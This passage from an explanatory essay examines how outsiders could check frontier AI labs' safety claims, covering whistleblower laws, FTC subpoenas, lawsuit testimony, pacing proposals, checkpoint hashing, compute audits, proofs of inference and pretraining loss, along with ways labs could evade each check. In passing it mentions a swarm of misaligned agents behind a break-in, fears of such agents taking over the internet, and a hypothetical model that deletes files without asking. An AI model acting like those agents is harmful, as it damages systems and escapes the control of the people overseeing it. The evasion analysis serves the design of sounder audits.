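Restrictions can also affect what staff publish while still at a lab. Miles Brundage, *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Laws that protect whistleblowers help the people who use them, and they also make the silence of other staff more informative because speaking is safer.

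### What whistleblower laws protect

In June 2024 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were inadequate because no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by saying it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board committee on safety. A hotline may be useful to employees, but outsiders learn nothing from it if the company keeps the reports to itself.

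California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations of the law's safety provisions, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. It also protects reports about lawful activities if the employee has reasonable cause to believe they pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who reports monthly updates.

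If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps employees because the company usually has the records of why it fired someone.

The protection has three large gaps:

- **Who can report:** It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are not covered, and neither is an engineer on another team who happens to notice a problem.
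- **Whom they can tell:** It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators.
- **What they can report:** Much careless conduct is lawful and falls short of a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. An employee who revealed that a safety team got 2% of a company's computing power instead of 20% might not qualify.

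The October dismissals illustrate the second gap. Even if Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him over his communication with METR, this part of SB 53 would probably not protect him, because METR is not a government authority. Other employment laws might protect him.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could not sign away these rights, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill would still mainly protect reports to authorities and within the company, so a source who went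 straight to the press would have less protection.

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act and answer follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered such reports. The rules protect former employees and contractors too, but generally require a suspected breach of EU law or conduct that defeats its purpose. They protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco may also struggle to rely on these rules against an American employer.

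### Subpoenas

Regulators can compel labs to hand over information. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. The first details of their contents came from one unnamed person who spoke to Axios, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

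Each demand runs to about 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so having both marketing and incident records is useful. Investigators can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote to one another at the time. Companies have much less control over this comparison than over what they show an embedded evaluator.

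On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, without naming them. OpenAI had said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

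The FTC has limited power to verify safety claims. It looks for harm to consumers, which may not include a lab's risky internal use of an unreleased model. It also generally keeps evidence confidential while it investigates, so the public may see little unless the agency brings a case or announces a settlement. Regulators can also have motives of their own. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm this.

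### Sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Private lawsuits can also force the disclosure of evidence, much of which becomes public. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony in which Murati said under oath that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board.

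The Wall Street Journal had published a similar account in 2025 without naming its source. Murati's testimony makes the story much more credible because she took part in the conversation, gave her name and could face prosecution for lying under oath. But it is still her account of a private conversation, and she had left OpenAI to start a competitor.

Testimony can also show that evidence is weaker than it looked. Before the board tried to remove Altman in 2023, Sutskever gave directors a long memo accusing him of a pattern of dishonesty. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) cites the memo and notes by Dario Amodei as evidence that people close to Altman questioned whether he could be trusted. The alleged deceptions included misleading colleagues about safety requirements. But when Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in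 October 2025, he said most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. Where the memo relies on what Murati told him, he and Murati count as one source.

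## How claims of restraint could be checked

Leaks, lawsuits and subpoenas mostly reveal things that a lab did. A claim of restraint is a lab's statement that it did less, or went slower, than it could have. Restraint is an absence, so outsiders have to ask what trace it would leave, and whether a lab that had not held back could leave the same one. Four common claims would leave different traces:

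- **"We tested for X days":** dated records of when the final weights existed and when staff or customers began using them, and test logs from the days between.
- **"We withheld this model":** the model's absence from the lab's products, which anyone can see, and usage logs that show who ran it inside the lab.
- **"We spend this share of computing power on safety":** logs that account for all of the lab's machines and what each job was for.
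- **"We slowed down":** slower progress, and evidence that the lab could have gone faster.

A lab's claim that it slowed down is the hardest of these to verify, because checking it requires knowing how fast the lab would otherwise have moved. Slow progress alone doesn't confirm the claim, since a failed training run can also cause it.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field.

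Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned the idea into a plan that September. He gave two reasons for acting. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

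Amodei does not want labs to stop training models. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
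3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of any pacing commitment. The plan requires verification because a lab that slows down loses ground to any rival that doesn't. A lab therefore has little reason to agree unless it can tell whether the others are slowing down too.

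An obvious objection is that rivalry also invites cheating. A lab could promise to slow down, carry on in secret and gain a lead while its competitors wait. Suppose it would gain G if nobody noticed and lose L if someone did. Then cheating pays whenever:

chance of detection < G ÷ (G + L)

A 25% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable if the penalty is three times the prize, but even a 90% chance isn't enough if the prize is ten times the penalty. People who expect the first company or country with very advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage therefore need either extremely reliable checks or enormous penalties.

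The objection is strongest when the rivals are countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. One leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On this view, the United States could slow down, discover that China had cheated, and still catch up. Cheating would then be less dangerous to the United States, but it would still be just as hard to detect.

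Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Governments might eventually check compliance with such a deal using security features in AI chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

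*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A reliable check would make the company's motive matter less, because it would work equally well whether or not the company was sincere.

Nobody can check the pace of AI development until the parties agree on what to measure. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means. It could mean a cap on computing power for research, a waiting period for new models or a limit on what the models can do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026) outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

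### Filing a fingerprint and waiting

One of the most precise proposals comes from annawang, writing in a personal capacity. A lab would have to file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait a set number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so a lab can file the hash without revealing anything useful about the model. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90 as models became more capable.

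With invented dates, the rule would work like this:

1. On March 1 the lab saves a checkpoint, calculates its hash and sends the hash to the auditor, who records the date.
2. For the next ten days the lab may test the checkpoint and continue training from it, but staff may not use it for programming or research.
3. On March 12 the model is in use. The auditor calculates a hash from the weights on the lab's machines.
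4. The auditor compares this hash with the one from March 1, and they match.

The match proves that the exact weights in use on March 12 existed by March 1, because making different weights with the same hash is practically impossible. The lab therefore had 11 days to test the version that staff now use. A lab that gives evaluators an early checkpoint and then changes it can't show this.

The matching hashes provide almost no evidence that the lab tested the model carefully, or at all, because a lab that left the file untouched on a disk would have the same hashes as one whose testers worked every day. They also don't rule out that staff used the model for research on March 5. The auditor would need usage logs to check that.

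The hash covers only the weights. The lab could rewrite the model's standing instructions, remove a filter or give the model new tools on March 11, and the hash would still match. It could also submit hashes of those files, though it changes them much more often than the weights.

If the lab calculates the hash on March 12, it can also send the auditor the old hash again while running a different system. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the system they are using is the one an inspector tested. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now normally provide reproducible builds with a hash for each component.

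Ten days is also short. The EU's code of practice, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

The waiting period would also apply to patches. Suppose the lab discovers on March 14 that the model sometimes deletes files without asking, and retrains it to stop. The new weights have a new hash, so the wait starts over. If the lab files the new hash on March 15, staff can't use the corrected model until March 25, but they can keep using the faulty one, which has already completed its wait.

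annawang proposes an exception for emergencies. The auditor could let the lab use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or revoke the permission. Deleted files might not count as an emergency, so the lab would have to stop using the model, tolerate the fault or block the behavior with a filter. A filter leaves the weights unchanged and needs no wait, but for the same reason it leaves no trace in the auditor's records.

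A lab could file a new checkpoint every day, whether or not it intended to test any. On March 11 it could pick the one from March 1, test it for a single day and put it into use on March 12. The auditor would see the same dates and matching hashes as in the honest case. To make this harder, the auditor could require the lab to file hashes of its test logs each day, so that nobody could write them afterwards. Even with early filing, the rule would still have some effect, because staff would have to work with a model that is at least ten days old.

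A more serious evasion is to use a checkpoint without ever filing it. The auditor can't detect this by matching hashes, because the checkpoint isn't in the register. The auditor would need a way to examine everything that runs on the lab's machines, which is the completeness problem again.

A lab could also exploit the rule's definitions. The wait applies only to model families with a checkpoint substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and the lab itself first judges whether a family qualifies. annawang proposes penalizing labs that wrongly claim an exemption. Staff might also do ordinary research with a new model and call it safety testing.

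Hashing takes little compute and is already routine in software, so a lab and an auditor could start filing hashes at once. The waiting rule is only a proposal, and its main drawback is the delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a much stricter version, in which labs could not use a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. A lag that long would leave time for tests and also limit how quickly models could help to build better ones.

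### Three other tools

Auditors could combine filed hashes with records of computing use, cryptographic proofs of which model produced an answer, and measurements of how fast models are improving.

| Tool | What it needs | Main cost | Status in December 2026 | Claims it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed hashes | An auditor with access to the weights in use | Delay before a new model is useful | Hashing is routine, the waiting rule is a proposal | Testing time, in part |
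| Computing records | Logs from every machine and agreed categories | Staff time, and exposing research plans to an auditor | Proposal | Share spent on safety; withholding and slowing down, in part |
| Proofs of inference | A commitment to particular weights | 70 to 95 times overhead | Open-source prototype | None alone, but can link a tested model to the one in use |
| Pretraining loss | The same test text for every model, and a full list of models | Competitors learn where the lab stands | One lab's published record | Slowing down, in part |

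### Records of computing use

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Under their plan, a lab would first log every job on its machines, including who ran it, for how long and, where relevant, with which model. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. Then AI systems and staff would sort the jobs by whether they helped make models more capable, and the lab would publish the totals.

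In their example, a lab uses 64% of its computing power for research and development that improves capabilities, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. Because this last category is so small, a little relabeling would change it a lot. If the lab reclassified a tenth of its capabilities work as other research, that category would rise from 4% to 10.4%. The lab could then claim to have more than doubled its safety research, even though it was running the same experiments as before.

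Some relabeling could be honest, because an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge that many cases are unclear. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the argument by requiring a lab to spend a minimum share, perhaps 25%, on safety work and publish nearly all the code and results. The lab could still use that share to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements too.

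The lab might also leave machines out. Suppose it reports that 15% of its computing power goes to capabilities, but the report covers only 90% of its machines and the hidden tenth does nothing else. The true share is then:

0.9 × 15% + 10% = 23.5%

An auditor could look for machines missing from a lab's logs by comparing the logs with the lab's chip purchases, data center leases and electricity use. Machines rented in another company's name would be harder to find.

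Complete records would help check several claims. They could have settled how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received. They would also expose unfiled checkpoints and show whether staff were using a model that the lab said it was withholding. But labs have to agree to the audit, and Anthropic dropped METR's check of its computing power.

Records are weaker evidence that a lab slowed down. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by a year, but they say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. A lab under a cap would have a strong reason to find more efficient methods. If it doubled the progress it made with each chip, it could halve its use of chips and advance as fast as before.

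### Proofs of which model answered

The company behind an API, or a service that passes questions between companies, could secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer chose. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to rule this out. (Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer.) The system, FlashProve, uses zkSNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that can keep the model's weights secret.

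The provider commits to a model by publishing a value that it can't later match to different weights. It then runs the model on the customer's question and produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. The customer's software checks the proof. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help protect customers and verify compliance with pacing requirements.

Proofs of inference are still slow to generate. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes earlier zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. FlashProve reduces the overhead to between 70 and 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a common design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token.) That is a large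 improvement, but no company would accept that overhead on every answer.

A lab could reduce the extra computing by proving only a random sample of its answers. If it proved one answer in a thousand, the extra computing would come to between 7% and 9.5%. The auditor would have to choose the sample after the lab had answered, since otherwise the lab could run the promised model only when it expected a check. As with interviews, each extra check lowers the chance of missing a problem. With 300 proofs, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching a lab that substituted another model for 1% of its answers.

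Checkers with access to the weights can use methods that require less computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it answers. Someone with the same weights can repeat the calculations and detect a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. This suits open-weight models. For a private model, the lab would have to give the weights to an auditor or let the auditor run the check inside the lab.

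Proofs of inference would fill a gap in the hash-and-wait rule, which relies on the lab to report its own hash. If the commitment and the filed hash referred to the same weights, an auditor could confirm which model had answered. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. Such a proof would let an auditor or user know whether outside test results still apply. Labs also have a reason to want it, since it could reveal that an insider had tampered with a model.

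A proof applies only to the answer it comes with. A lab could attach a proof to every answer it gave customers and still run a secret model for its researchers. The proofs also contain no information about how long anyone tested the model, why the lab released it, or how much computing power went to safety.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of pace

Outsiders could measure how quickly a lab's models improve instead of counting its machines. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a common measure for this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record as a first step.

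Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Testers can then give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

This is also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, and one that gave each of them 60% would score about 0.51.

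OpenAI published the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

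Perplexity reflects how efficiently a lab uses its computing power, which computing records miss. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power seems to be a large part of the recent acceleration. A lab that used half as many chips twice as efficiently would look slower in its computing records but not in its perplexity.

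Outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's figures, because they have neither the unreleased models nor the test text. If OpenAI published the text, it could end up in training data and inflate later scores. An auditor could keep a secret sample of text and test every lab's models on it, which would also allow comparisons between labs. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, so other labs may be reluctant to publish theirs.

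The loss also covers only part of a model's development. Labs train models much further after pretraining, for example with reinforcement learning, so a lab could slow pretraining while speeding up everything else. It could also leave its best model out. METR's chart arranges the models by release date, so a lab that held each new model back longer than the last would seem to be slowing down even if it trained them at the same pace.

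Suppose OpenAI announced that it had halved its pace, and its loss then fell by 0.078 a year instead of 0.156. The figures would match the announcement, but a shortage of good data or training problems could produce the same result. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release among the setbacks that delayed at least one frontier lab, OpenAI, by weeks to months in 2026. To tell restraint from bad luck, an auditor would also need computing records showing that the lab had machines it could have used for capabilities research but didn't.

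A pause is easier to define than a slower pace because it has a beginning and an end, but outsiders also need to know why it ended. The post *openai has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI's condition for resuming development, which was that its safeguards "would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI had never published that standard. The post argues that even if OpenAI's safety committee followed every step of the review, outsiders would not learn whether the safeguards were good enough. If a lab published its criteria before it paused, an evaluator could compare them with what the lab had done by the time it resumed.

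### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. *Beware delaying public deployment* says the company has voluntarily kept Mythos from the public for four months so far. Anyone could confirm that Mythos was not publicly available by trying to buy access.

Outsiders could also learn a good deal about the model's abilities from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. The institute had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so its results make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger to attract attention. But the public had to rely on the institute's account, because ordinary researchers had no access to the model and couldn't repeat the tests.

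A software company that received a report of a flaw could confirm for itself that the flaw was real, but not that Mythos had found it without human help. A proof of inference could in principle show that the model had produced a particular answer, though it would not show how many people had helped write the question.

A lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal deployment. If a lab's own researchers keep using the model to build its successor, the lab can advance as fast as before while the public knows less about what the newest models can do. Usage logs could show how much Anthropic's staff relied on Mythos during those months.

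A lab's motive for withholding a model is much harder to check than the model's abilities, because outsiders would see a dangerous model they couldn't buy whatever the motive was. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos solely to prevent harm. A lab might also withhold a powerful model because it had too few chips to serve millions of customers, because a few large clients would pay more for limited access, or because it didn't want competitors to train their own models on its answers.

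Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of labs concerned mainly about safety would withhold such a model and warn the public about it, and that 60% of labs with mainly commercial reasons would do the same. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that safety was the main reason should raise that to only 60% after seeing a lab do both.

Evidence that restraint was expensive would be more persuasive. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Computing records could show whether the company had spare machines that could have served Mythos to paying customers. But nobody can measure the revenue from a launch that didn't happen, and a company may accept a loss now because it expects a reputation for caution to increase its revenue later.

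Internal messages from before the decision would also help, particularly if they showed executives rejecting a profitable launch over the objections of their sales staff. An embedded evaluator or a court might obtain them. But the messages would record only what people argued, and executives with both safety and commercial reasons might not themselves know which had decided the matter.
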